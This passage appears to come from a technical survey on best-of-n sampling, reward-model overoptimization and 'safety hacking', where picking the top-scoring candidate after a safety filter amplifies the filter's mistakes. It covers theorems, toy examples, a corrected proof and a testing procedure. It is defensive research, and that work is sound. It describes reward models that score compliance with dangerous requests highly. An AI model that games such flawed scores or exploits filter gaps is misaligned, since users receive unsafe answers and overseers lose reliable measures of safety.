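| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

With normal noise, a score of 10 most likely combines a quality of 5 with an error of 5, because two moderately extreme values are more likely than one very extreme value. With Student's t noise, a huge error is much more likely than exceptional quality to explain the score. The score then provides almost no information about quality, and the output's quality is close to average.

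With normal noise, the base model would almost never write an output that scores 10, but with Student's t noise, about one output in 900 scores above 10. Best-of-1,000 would therefore return such an output about two times in three, and users would then get a worse answer than if the system had returned an output that scored 3.

Kwa and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, when a system keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold, their expected quality returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises without limit. Best-of-n behaves similarly, because its winners come mostly from a top-scoring fraction of the base model's outputs that is only a few times 1/n. The main assumptions are that the error is independent of quality, that the error's tail is heavy in a slightly stricter sense than defined above, and that quality has a clearly thinner tail than the error. If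 quality is also heavy-tailed, as profits are for a trading system, an extreme score may well reflect extremely high quality.

They also prove the opposite for errors whose tails are thinner than exponential, such as normal errors. If these errors are independent of quality and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit as the threshold rises. Laplace errors fall between the two cases, and expected quality levels off. More generally, if the logarithm of the errors' density is concave, as it is for normal and Laplace errors, expected quality never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of quality. This is a standard result in statistics.

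A separate theorem covers training with a KL penalty, which developers use in the hope that staying close to the base model will keep the score trustworthy. If the score is heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence from the base model. For example, if the base model's scores follow the same Student's t distribution, with a mean of 0, raising the probability of scores above 1,000 to 1% raises the average to about 15, with a divergence of about 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of scores above 100,000 to 0.01% gives the same average with a divergence of about 0.0024 nats. In both cases almost all outputs stay the same, so average quality barely changes if errors produced the extreme scores.

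This theorem does not require the error to be independent of quality, but it shows only that such models exist. Kwa and colleagues note that training might not find them. Best-of-n cannot single out one extreme region like this because it always applies the same reweighting by rank.

### Real scores and errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, using two open models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores on random strings of tokens. Starling's scores on random strings were harder to classify.

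Sampling reveals little about the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched directly for token strings that Starling scored highly. The best string they found was so improbable that a model returning it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by more than 13 nats, while its average score would rise by less than 0.03. The theorem describes the opposite case, in which a model gets extreme scores while staying close to the original model.

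These tests measured the tails of scores, and a score without heavy tails suggests, but does not prove, that its errors have none either. The two models are also small and several years old. If heavy tails are absent and quality still falls under selection, the likely explanation is that the independence assumption is wrong. Kwa and colleagues reach this conclusion about the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. They allow that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had them even though the open ones do not.

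They also show that even a slight dependence between the score's error and quality can make stricter selection lower quality. In their example, the score is unbiased at every level of quality, and quality is standard normal. The score has normal noise with variance 4 for outputs with quality between −1 and 1, and is exact for all others. Keeping every output that scores above 1 gives a mean quality of about 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3, which about 5% of outputs exceed, lowers the mean to about 0.34. Most outputs that pass the higher threshold have quality between −1 and 1 and a large positive error, because such errors are more common than outputs with quality above 3.

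As the threshold rises further, mean quality should go to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say. An ordinary output needs a smaller error to pass if its quality is near the top of its range, and under normal noise this advantage grows with the threshold. Their point still holds, because mean quality stays bounded instead of rising without limit, and it falls by more than half on the way to 1.

Neither light tails nor a correct average is therefore enough to make heavy selection safe. An operator also has to know whether large positive errors fall disproportionately on mediocre or bad outputs. The cases from translation and mathematics suggest that they often do. For example, being empty makes a translation bad and also inflates its score.

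### The 2022 scaling law

Gao and colleagues tried to predict the turning point from data. Human judgments would have cost too much at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. A base model with 1.2 billion parameters generated candidate answers, and the gold model scored the one that the proxy rated highest.

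With d the square root of the KL divergence, average gold quality in best-of-n followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where the base model's average quality is 0, and α and β are constants to be fitted for each proxy. They chose this formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it with up to 60,000 candidates, where it still predicted the results well. For reinforcement learning, a different formula fitted better, with log d in place of the last d.

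The first term can be explained by how the mean winning score grows with d. For normally distributed scores, that mean is about 1.3·d standard deviations for n between 10 and 1,000. In the example with independent normal noise, quality is therefore nearly linear in d, with α about 0.93 and β equal to 0. Gao and colleagues accordingly link regressional Goodhart to α and attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart.

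The slope of the curve is α − 2βd. Setting it to zero puts the peak at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n of about 147.

| Candidates | Predicted quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |

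The best n is hard to locate because n grows exponentially with KL. It would be about 43 if β were 0.3 and about 1,400 if β were 0.2. But quality changes little near the peak. With the original β of 0.25, 43 candidates reach 97% of peak quality and 1,400 reach 94%. The first 16 candidates reach 90%, so an operator who is unsure of β loses little by stopping early.

Larger proxies did better in these experiments, and α and β changed smoothly as the number of parameters grew. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A base model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than the smaller one because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL.

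The law describes an average over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave quite differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned the right answer, a sponge. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a much lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, whose gold score of 0.55 was also higher than the sponge's. The gold model is itself a stand-in for what people want, and the experiment could not measure how far its scores depart from that.

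### What later work confirms

The same rise and fall has appeared with other models. Khalaf and colleagues used a similar design with a 1.4-billion-parameter base model, a gold model trained on human preferences, and proxies with 44 million parameters. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, quality rose and then fell. In others, the proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's from the start, and the base model did best without any selection. Yu and colleagues also found a decline when they compared answers with known solutions, so it is not an artifact of using one reward model to evaluate another.

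Training methods that use no separate reward model are affected too. Direct preference optimization and its relatives train a language model directly on comparisons, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that they deteriorate in a similar way at high KL divergence. It also reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the problem, though each round helps less than the last.

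Support for exact formulas is weaker. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates, and recorded the highest gold quality that each proxy reached. Theory predicted that this peak would grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That curve explained 99.2% of the variation, but the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. Both fit much better than the square root of the number of comparisons (80.3%) or the number itself (57.1%). On either of the better curves, a tenfold increase in comparisons raises the peak by at most about as much as the previous tenfold increase did.

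*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that write out their judgments. Peak quality was higher with larger judges and with larger trained models. The paper warns against treating its fit as a universal law, because the fit used six coefficients for only 16 configurations and the same learned evaluator both picked the best checkpoints and rated them. It also does not present its fits of quality against KL as evidence, because the processing history of the KL values could not be fully reconstructed. It therefore neither supports nor contradicts the formula from 2022.

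On a cautious reading, the general shape has held up across several settings, but α and β are specific to one combination of base model, proxy and prompts. An operator who wants to use the formula therefore has to fit it to their own system. Gao and colleagues called for tests in other settings.

### Can quality turn more than once?

A formula fitted to data doesn't describe systems with a different curve, so Khalaf and colleagues sought a guarantee that would cover all of them. They describe quality as a function of the score quantile u and ask how average quality changes as selection gets stronger. Their theorem applies to methods that shift probability steadily toward higher scores. Best-of-n is one such method, because going from 5 to 10 candidates multiplies the density at u by 2u⁵, which rises with u.

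According to the theorem, for any such method and any bounded, non-negative true quality, average quality either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. It can therefore only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper relates these four regimes to the slope of quality at the two ends of the score range.

| Regime | Quality near the lowest scores | Quality near the highest scores | Claimed effect of stronger selection |
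|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises or is level | Rises or is level | Quality keeps rising |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | Quality rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls | Rises | Quality falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls or is level | Falls or is level | Quality keeps falling |

One of their examples shows the second regime. Quality is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which is highest at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. Average quality under best-of-n is then proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)), which is highest at n = 12 and n = 13 and declines as n grows further.

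The general claim, however, is false. Let quality be 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. This could describe a score that ranks decent answers above poor ones, ranks polished but wrong answers above both, and gives its very highest scores to answers that are polished and right. The average quality of best-of-n is the probability that the winner falls in one of the two good ranges:

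$$0.9^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.999^n$$

| Candidates | Average quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 0.07 |
| 300 | 0.26 |
| 3,000 | 0.95 |

Quality rises, falls and rises again, so it has two turning points. The example meets all of the theorem's stated conditions, since this quality is bounded, non-negative and not zero everywhere. The turning points do not depend on the sudden jumps, because replacing the jumps with steep enough slopes would make the curve smooth and change the averages by an arbitrarily small amount.

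The error is in one step of the proof. Khalaf and colleagues write the slope of average quality as the average of the product of quality and (1/n + log u). For any given n, this product changes sign at most once as u rises. They then apply Samuel Karlin's theorem that averaging a function over densities of this kind cannot create additional sign changes as n varies. But the theorem requires the function to be the same for all n, and this product depends on n.

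For best-of-n, a weaker claim can be rescued. Write q(u) for quality at quantile u and Q(n) for its average over winners. If q is smooth, integrating by parts and then differentiating with respect to n gives

$$Q'(n) = \int_0^1 q'(u)\,(-\log u)\,u^n\,du$$

The function being averaged here, q′(u)(−log u), does not depend on n and has the same sign as the slope of quality, so Karlin's theorem applies. Average quality cannot have more turning points as n grows than the quality curve has as the score rises. If quality improves up to some score and worsens beyond it, average quality has at most one turning point.

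The left half of the regime table also needs a correction. Suppose that quality rises from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth of scores and then falls steadily back to 0 at the top. Average quality drops from 0.50 with one candidate to 0.37 with two, even though the table classifies this case as reward hacking, where selection should help at first. The slope at the lowest scores hardly matters because a single random candidate rarely lands there, and the highest-scoring of several candidates lands there even less often. A non-zero slope at the highest scores does determine whether quality eventually rises or falls as candidates are added, although in the earlier example this took more than 45 candidates.

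The 2026 survey repeats the claim that initial improvement followed by decline is "inevitable" for a broad class of methods. This claim is stronger than even the original theorem, which allows quality to improve throughout. Wahi is more careful and says the regimes hold under stated conditions, but those conditions are too weak to guarantee a single turning point.

It is unknown how often the gold score in real systems changes direction twice as n grows. In the riddle about holes and water, the selected answer was good, then bad, then another that the gold model scored highly, but one series of draws doesn't show what happens on average. Averaging over prompts can also create a second peak when each prompt has only one, if some prompts peak at a small n and others at a large n. A second turn matters most for automatic tuning, because HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing n,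 looks for the point where the slope is zero and relies on there being only one.

### Predicting the curve from ordinary samples

An operator can predict the effect of best-of-n without assuming how quality varies with score, because the reweighting formula uses only the quality of the base model's outputs at each score quantile. The operator samples many outputs per prompt, scores them, has people or a stronger model judge a selection, and averages the judgments with weights n·u^(n−1), where u is an output's score quantile. The same judgments can be reused to predict the effect of any n that the data can support.

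The judged outputs have to cover the top of the score range. About 95% of best-of-n winners come from the top 3/n of the base model's outputs, which for 256 candidates is the top 1.2%. If 1,000 judgments were spread evenly over the outputs, only about 12 would fall in that top 1.2%, too few to detect a fault that affects one winner in 20. Judging a larger share of the high-scoring outputs, then weighting the judgments to correct for the oversampling, is more efficient.

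If judged quality still rises with the score within the top 1% of outputs, sampling more candidates is likely to help, up to a few hundred. If quality falls as the score rises there, heavier selection will favor worse outputs. Either way, the judgments can't be used to predict quality at n = 10,000, because the outputs that would be selected at that level are too rare to appear among those judged.

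## How picking the top score concentrates a filter's mistakes

How often filtered best-of-n returns a false acceptance depends on how common false acceptances are and on how high they score. Wachi and colleagues analyze these two factors separately.

Group A contains the safe outputs that the filter accepts, and group B contains the unsafe outputs that it accepts. Rejected outputs count as draws but can never be selected. For the question about paracetamol, group A contains the sound answers, and group B contains the fluent answer that overlooks the paracetamol in the cold remedy.

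### Choosing at random leaves the contamination unchanged

Whatever the value of n, a random accepted candidate is unsafe with a probability equal to the contamination:

$$\kappa = \frac{P(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

Sampling more candidates only makes the filter more likely to accept at least one. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proves the equivalent result for systems that look for correct answers. Their success rate rises with n toward the same kind of ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues found with weak tests. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that sampling more makes up for false rejections but can't raise this ceiling.

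Counting abstentions in the unsafe-output rate can obscure the effect of picking the top score. Suppose that a filter accepts 40% of outputs and that one in 40 accepted outputs is unsafe. With one candidate, the system returns an unsafe output for 1% of requests and abstains on 60%. With ten candidates, it almost never abstains, and the unsafe rate is close to 2.5% even without ranking the candidates. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) argues that on hard prompts, the probability of returning a wrongly accepted answer rises with the number of candidates. Part of such a rise can come from abstaining less often. To isolate the effect of picking the top score, an operator has to compute the rate among answered requests only, as Wachi and colleagues do.

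Ranking replaces the overall contamination with the contamination among high-scoring outputs. Let u be an output's score quantile among accepted outputs, and let c(u) be the share of outputs at that quantile that are unsafe. With m accepted candidates, the probability that the winner is unsafe is

$$\int_0^1 c(u)\, m\,u^{m-1}\, du$$

This is the best-of-n reweighting formula with contamination in place of quality. If c is the same at every score, the contamination rate is κ for any m. If c is higher at the top of the score range, a large enough m raises the rate above κ. Iyengar reaches the same conclusion for correct answers. Picking the top score replaces the average precision of the accepted answers with their precision at the top of the score range, and which is higher has to be measured.

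Some of Iyengar's data show that how well a score selects answers can depend on the task. One score, which combines the verdicts of many weaker checkers, picked correct answers to competition mathematics problems 86–93% of the time, against about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On graduate-level science questions, it did so only about 43% of the time, less often than a system that used a single judge call (46–49%). The comparison differs in both its checkers and its selection methods, so it does not isolate the effect of the upper tail.

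### Bounds for a finite number of candidates

The integral requires the contamination at every score. Wachi and colleagues derive bounds that require less. They define a joint upper tail for each group, which is the probability that one draw from the base model belongs to the group and also scores above a threshold t:

$$\Psi_A(t) = P(\text{in } A,\ \text{score} > t), \qquad \Psi_B(t) = P(\text{in } B,\ \text{score} > t)$$

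A joint tail depends on both how common a group is and how high its members score. If Ψ_B(t) is 0.002, B might make up 1% of all outputs, with a fifth of B's outputs scoring above t, or 0.2% of all outputs, with all of B's outputs scoring above t. The two cases are equivalent for the competition at that threshold.

For a lower bound on safety hacking, pick any t and consider the event that no candidate from A scores above t and at least one candidate from B does. The winner must then be unsafe. The probability that no candidate from A scores above t is (1 − Ψ_A)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that no candidate from either group does gives

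$$P(\text{safety hacking}) \ \ge\ (1-\Psi_A(t))^n - (1-\Psi_A(t)-\Psi_B(t))^n$$

The upper bound uses the opposite event at a threshold s. If at least one candidate from A scores above s and none from B does, the winner must be safe. Safety hacking can happen only when this event does not, so

$$P(\text{safety hacking}) \ \le\ 1 - (1-\Psi_B(s))^n + (1-\Psi_A(s)-\Psi_B(s))^n$$

Both bounds hold for every threshold, so we can search for the t that maximizes the lower bound and the s that minimizes the upper bound. A gap remains because neither event covers the case where both groups have a candidate above the threshold.

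A simpler version uses expected counts. Among n candidates, the expected numbers from A and B that score above t are nΨ_A(t) and nΨ_B(t). If the expected number of safe candidates above t is at most α, with α below 1, and the expected number of unsafe ones is at least γ, the probability of safety hacking is at least (1 − α)(1 − e^(−γ)). With 0.1 safe and 3 unsafe candidates expected above t, this lower bound is about 86%. If instead the expected number of unsafe candidates above t is at most α and the expected number of safe ones is at least γ, the probability is at most α + e^(−γ). With 0.01 unsafe and 5 safe candidates expected, this upper bound is about 1.7%.

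### When the probability tends to 1

The limit result follows from the lower bound. Suppose the threshold can be raised as n grows so that the expected number of safe candidates above it shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit. Then (1 − Ψ_A)ⁿ tends to 1 and (1 − Ψ_A − Ψ_B)ⁿ tends to 0, so the probability of safety hacking tends to 1. When scores vary continuously, such thresholds exist if Ψ_A(t)/Ψ_B(t) falls to zero as t rises. Wachi and colleagues describe this condition as the unsafe group having the heavier upper tail.

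If the ratio instead grows without limit, the rate of safety hacking approaches zero as n grows. If the unsafe share of accepted outputs settles at a fixed level at the highest scores, Iyengar's theorem implies that the rate approaches that level. For example, if one in ten of the highest-scoring accepted outputs is unsafe, the rate would level off at 10%, whether the system's contamination was 1% or 30%.

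"Heavier" has a different meaning here than in the results of Kwa and colleagues, who compare the tail of a score's errors with an exponential. Wachi and colleagues compare two groups with each other, so the unsafe group can have the heavier tail even if both groups' errors are normally distributed and thin-tailed, as long as its errors have a larger spread. The largest of n normal errors with standard deviation σ grows roughly as σ√(2 ln n), so as n increases, the best score in the group with the larger σ eventually exceeds the other group's best by any given amount. If the safe outputs are better by a fixed amount, the unsafe group's best score still overtakes theirs, but at a larger n.

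This is consistent with the finding that light-tailed errors do no lasting harm when they are independent of quality. Here the errors are larger for unsafe outputs, so they depend on the property the system is meant to select for.

The same statistics apply to hiring. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) studies employers who choose the applicants with the highest estimated quality, when the estimates are noisier for some groups than for others. These employers can under-represent groups with more precise estimates, even if they ignore group membership. A filtered decoder that picks the top score can likewise under-represent safe outputs if their scores are more precise than those of unsafe outputs.

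### A worked example

Wachi and colleagues illustrate the theory with a toy problem small enough to work by hand. A candidate is safe and accepted with probability 0.39, unsafe and accepted with probability 0.01, and rejected with probability 0.60. The filter makes no false rejections, so it classifies 99% of outputs correctly. The contamination, or the share of accepted outputs that are unsafe, is 0.01/0.40, or 2.5%. Safe accepted outputs have a true quality of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2. The score equals true quality plus normal noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe outputs and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

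On average the score favors safety. A random safe output outscores a random unsafe accepted one about 72% of the time. But the unsafe scores are spread much more widely, so the contamination varies greatly with the score:

| Score of an accepted output | Probability that it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4% |
| 1.2 | 2.2% |
| 1.4 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 50% |
| 1.6 | 85% |
| 1.8 | 99.7% |

For 64 candidates, the lower bound can be computed at t = 1.35, which is 2.75 standard deviations above the safe mean. About 0.30% of safe outputs exceed this score, so Ψ_A is 0.39 × 0.0030, or about 0.00116. The score is only 1.15 standard deviations above the unsafe mean, and 12.5% of unsafe outputs exceed it, so Ψ_B is 0.01 × 0.125, or 0.00125. Although safe outputs are 39 times as common overall, the two groups are about equally common above this score. The bound is then 0.99884⁶⁴ − 0.99759⁶⁴, which is 0.928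 − 0.857, or about 0.07.

Larger numbers of candidates require higher thresholds. With 1,024 candidates and t = 1.55, on average 0.04 safe candidates and 0.91 unsafe ones score above the threshold. With 8,192 candidates and t = 1.8, the averages are 0.0009 safe and 4.5 unsafe. The next table gives the resulting lower bounds, the upper bounds at well-chosen thresholds, and the exact probabilities from numerical integration.

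| Candidates (n) | Lower bound | Exact probability of safety hacking | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 7.2% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| 1,024 | 57.5% | 69.5% | 77.0% |
| 8,192 | 98.8% | 99.94% | 99.98% |

In the middle row, about 399 of the 1,024 candidates are safe and accepted, and about 10 are unsafe and accepted. Among these accepted candidates, the highest safe score averages about 1.39 and the highest unsafe score about 1.74. Unsafe scores vary more widely, so the top score usually belongs to an unsafe candidate even though there are far fewer of them.

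Wachi and colleagues also simulated the system, running 5,000 trials for each number of candidates n. Among trials in which the filter accepted at least one candidate, the rate of safety hacking rose from 0.023 with one candidate to 0.9996 with 8,192. The theory predicts 0.025 and 0.9994, which match the simulated rates to within simulation noise. Average true quality fell from about 0.786 to 0.200, the quality of the unsafe group. Over the same range, the winner's expected score rises from about 0.8 to about 2.6.

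At first, though, the rate falls, from 2.5% with a single accepted candidate to 1.4% with exactly two. This happens because unsafe outputs are also overrepresented among the lowest scores, and choosing the better of two removes most of those. The rate passes 2.5% again at about five accepted candidates, which takes 12 or 13 draws on average. A test that compared one candidate with four would therefore suggest that ranking makes this system safer.

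### Controls

To test whether the upper tails cause the rate to rise, Wachi and colleagues changed one part of the toy problem at a time. The rate stayed near the contamination for every n when they chose at random among accepted candidates. Removing the unsafe accepted group necessarily brought the rate to zero.

The most informative control is the equal-noise system described earlier, which stopped returning unsafe outputs by 32 candidates. Its scoring errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 in both the safe and unsafe groups, and the average true quality of the returned outputs rose to 0.8. Although the errors had equal tails, the safe group's scores had the heavier upper tail because the unsafe outputs' lower quality shifted their whole score distribution down by 0.6.

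They also varied the noise of the unsafe group while keeping n at 8,192:

| Standard deviation of the unsafe group's noise | Rate of safety hacking at n = 8,192 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.697 |
| 1.0 | 0.9996 |
| 1.2 | 0.9998 |

When the unsafe group's noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, three times the safe group's, safe outputs still win about 30% of the time. The limit theorem guarantees that an unsafe output will almost certainly win given enough candidates, but it does not specify how many. At a standard deviation of 0.25, the theorem still applies, but the two upper tails do not cross until n is on the order of 10⁴⁰. No real system samples that many candidates, and at any practical n the results would be like those of the equal-noise control. The finite-n bounds are therefore more useful to an operator than the limit.

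### Why good averages give no guarantee

Developers often report a filter's quality as an average error. Wachi and colleagues give an example showing that no average error, however low, can rule out safety hacking at every n.

In this example, the base model can write only two outputs. One is safe and has probability 1 − ε. The other is unsafe and has probability ε. The filter rates the safe output 1, which is correct, and gives the unsafe one a rating of exactly b, the threshold for acceptance, when it should be 0. Both outputs have a true quality of 0, but the score overrates the unsafe one by some positive amount ξ. Each model thus errs only on the unsafe output, and the root-mean-square errors, a common kind of average error, are

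$$\text{filter: } b\sqrt{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{score: } \xi\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

Both shrink to zero as ε does. But the unsafe output wins whenever the base model writes it at least once, so the probability of safety hacking is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

For example, suppose ε = 1/10,000, b = 0.95 and ξ = 0.1. The filter's average error is then 0.0095 and the score's is 0.001. With 30,000 candidates, the system still returns the unsafe output about 95% of the time. The size of ξ doesn't affect this rate, because the decoder uses only the order of the scores.

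Errors on rare outputs barely change an average but can decide which output is selected. The toy problem shows the same for pairwise ranking accuracy. The score there ranks safe outputs above unsafe ones in 72% of pairs, yet the system ends up returning almost only unsafe outputs.

*ROC-N-Reroll*, a theoretical paper on imperfect verifiers, also supports this. A ROC curve plots the share of good outputs that pass a threshold against the share of bad outputs that pass it, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The paper proves that the accuracy of best-of-n on a given problem depends on the shape of this curve. The 72% in the toy problem is the area under the whole curve, but with many candidates only the strict end matters.

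Even in this worst-case construction, an operator who limits n benefits from a better filter. For a fixed n, the risk is at most nε, so it shrinks along with the filter's mistakes. The risk stays high only if n grows as fast as 1/ε. With ε at one in 10,000, a system that samples 256 candidates returns the unsafe output at most about 2.5% of the time, and cutting ε by a factor of ten lowers that to about 0.26%.

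This example is constructed so that every unsafe output the filter wrongly accepts scores higher than every safe output. As a counterexample, it refutes the general claim that low average errors are enough for safety under unlimited search, but it doesn't show that real filters and scores make their errors in this pattern. How close a real system comes to it has to be measured. In Wachi and colleagues' language-model experiments, the rate of safety hacking rose with one reward model and fell with another.

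### Why unsafe outputs might score higher

The theorems take the upper tails as given. Several explanations for these tails are plausible, but no experiment described here establishes which of them hold in a real system.

A score trained on helpfulness rewards compliance with harmful requests. Safety hacking rose with the reward model Beaver, which comes from *Safe RLHF*. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. They trained Beaver only on the helpfulness rankings and a second model, the cost model, on the harmlessness rankings. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The answer that complies ranks higher for helpfulness because it is more complete and better structured, while the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

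Dai and colleagues meant the cost model to limit what the reward model could encourage. A system that ranks with the reward model alone depends on the filter to catch all the harm. If the filter misses a harmful answer, the ranking doesn't penalize the harm, and the answer scores higher for being complete.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, measured how strong this preference can be. They trained 54 small reward models on a standard dataset of human preferences, using only its helpfulness comparisons, only its harmlessness comparisons, or both. They then tested how often each kind of model preferred the better of two answers, where guessing would be right half the time.

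| Test pairs | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous request, better to refuse | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Offensive request, better to refuse | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Harmless request, better to answer | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

The models trained on helpfulness almost always gave the higher score to the answer that complied with a dangerous request. Training on both kinds of comparison helped, but the resulting models still did worse than guessing on dangerous requests. The models trained only on harmlessness (last row) made the opposite mistake, scoring refusals above good answers.

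These models used GPT-2 and SmolLM2, which are far weaker than the models behind current reward models. But *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, found a similar tension among stronger ones. Those that ranked high on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness. The paper suggests that helpfulness favors detailed answers while harmlessness favors refusals.

This evidence supports the compliance explanation but does not confirm it for filtered systems. Each test pair compares a refusal with an answer that complies, but a filter removes many of the openly harmful answers before ranking. The ones it misses may be vague or only partly compliant, and may therefore score lower. The explanation also applies mainly to requests that a safe system should refuse. A safe answer to the question about paracetamol can be just as detailed as a dangerous one, so a preference for compliance would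 not favor either.

For such questions, a difference in accuracy may matter more. If unsafe outputs of a certain kind were rare in the reward model's training data, their scores would probably have larger errors in both directions, and the outputs scored too high would fill the top of the ranking. In the toy problem, likewise, the unsafe outputs score lower on average and win only because their scores vary more.

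The filter and the score might also make the same mistakes. A calm tone and a few standard warnings could lead a filter to accept a dangerous answer and a reward model to rate it highly. Iyengar gives some evidence, from mathematics rather than safety, that learned evaluators often fail together. Of 11,015 wrong answers, a third were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. If shared mistakes are common, false acceptances would score higher than other unsafe outputs, and testing the score on unsafe text in general would underestimate the problem.

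The explanations predict different curves at small n. Suppose that in the toy problem both groups had a standard deviation of 0.2, but unsafe outputs scored 0.2 higher on average, perhaps because they comply with the request. The rate of safety hacking would then rise immediately, from 2.5% with one accepted candidate to 3.8% with two. If the unsafe scores instead had the same mean but a wider spread, the rate would start flat before rising, and if their mean were also lower, it would dip first. An early rise would therefore suggest that unsafe outputs generally score higher, while a late rise would suggest occasional large scoring errors.

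### What the theory covers

The theorems describe one prompt at a time. Prompts can have very different tails, which an average can hide. Wachi and colleagues show that if the tail condition holds for a share ρ of prompts, the overall rate of safety hacking eventually reaches at least ρ. If ρ is 2%, the average could level off at 2% and look harmless, even though the system returned unsafe outputs almost every time for that 2% of prompts. A user who wants harmful answers could search for such prompts, and the rate on ordinary traffic would then be a poor measure of the risk.

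The theory also assumes a single true safety standard, so the contamination and both upper tails depend on whose standard the operator adopts.

For each prompt, the results require that n candidates be drawn independently from the same distribution, passed once through a fixed filter, and ranked once. The same bounds hold for an AI agent's runs if the agent carries out a task n times independently and the filter and score are applied to each complete run.

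These results do not apply when earlier scores influence later candidates, as in beam search, other forms of tree search, and systems that revise a draft after seeing its score. Wachi and colleagues suggest that such methods may amplify a filter's errors more strongly because they repeatedly steer the writing toward high scores, but the paper does not prove or measure this. The bound of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ on how common a rare fault can become does not hold either, because a search that extends only the highest-scoring partial texts can reach complete outputs that the base model would almost never write in n independent attempts.

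Work on mathematical reasoning suggests that the concern is realistic. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) studies verifiers that rate partial solutions as a model writes them. It starts from the observation that seemingly harmless errors in such a verifier can compound from step to step and cause standard decoding methods to fail catastrophically. These verifiers rate progress toward a solution instead of safety, so the result does not show how often a step-by-step search would exploit a safety filter.

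## Testing a system that filters and then ranks

Testing the filter alone measures the contamination but not the amplification, so an operator also has to test the base model, the filter and the score together. The test below measures both by comparing the system's output with an accepted candidate picked at random.

### The procedure

1. Collect prompts that resemble the system's real traffic, and a separate set from people who try to obtain harmful answers.
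2. For each prompt, sample one large pool of candidates from the base model at the settings used in deployment. The pool must be at least as large as the largest n of interest.
3. Run the filter and the score once on every candidate and store the results.
4. Label the safety of the candidates with an evaluator that took no part in filtering, ranking or tuning.
5. For each n on a grid such as 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the deployed value, compute how often filtered best-of-n returns an unsafe output, how often it abstains, and how often a random accepted candidate is unsafe.
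6. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts.

Using the same pool throughout removes much of the noise from the comparison. The winner and the random candidate come from the same accepted set, so any systematic difference between them comes from the ranking. An operator can test a different score by ranking the stored candidates again, without generating or labelling anything new.

The last step matters because candidates for the same prompt resemble each other. Fifty prompts with 256 candidates each give 12,800 labels, but these labels provide little information about new prompts. Shah and Li (2026) therefore treat each prompt and its whole pool of candidates as one independent unit when they calculate confidence intervals in *Holdout Best-of-N*.

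### Estimating every smaller n from one pool

The appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a question-answering system that browsed the web, describes an efficient way to estimate the result for a given n, which is to draw one pool of M candidates and average over every possible subset of size n. The more obvious method for n = 64, repeatedly drawing 64 candidates and recording the winner, is wasteful because each run gives only one result and doesn't help to estimate the result for n = 32.

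Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the pool by score and number the candidates from 1 (lowest) to M (highest). The candidate with number i wins a subset if the subset contains it and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 candidates below it. The share of subsets that it wins is therefore

$$w_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{M}{n}$$

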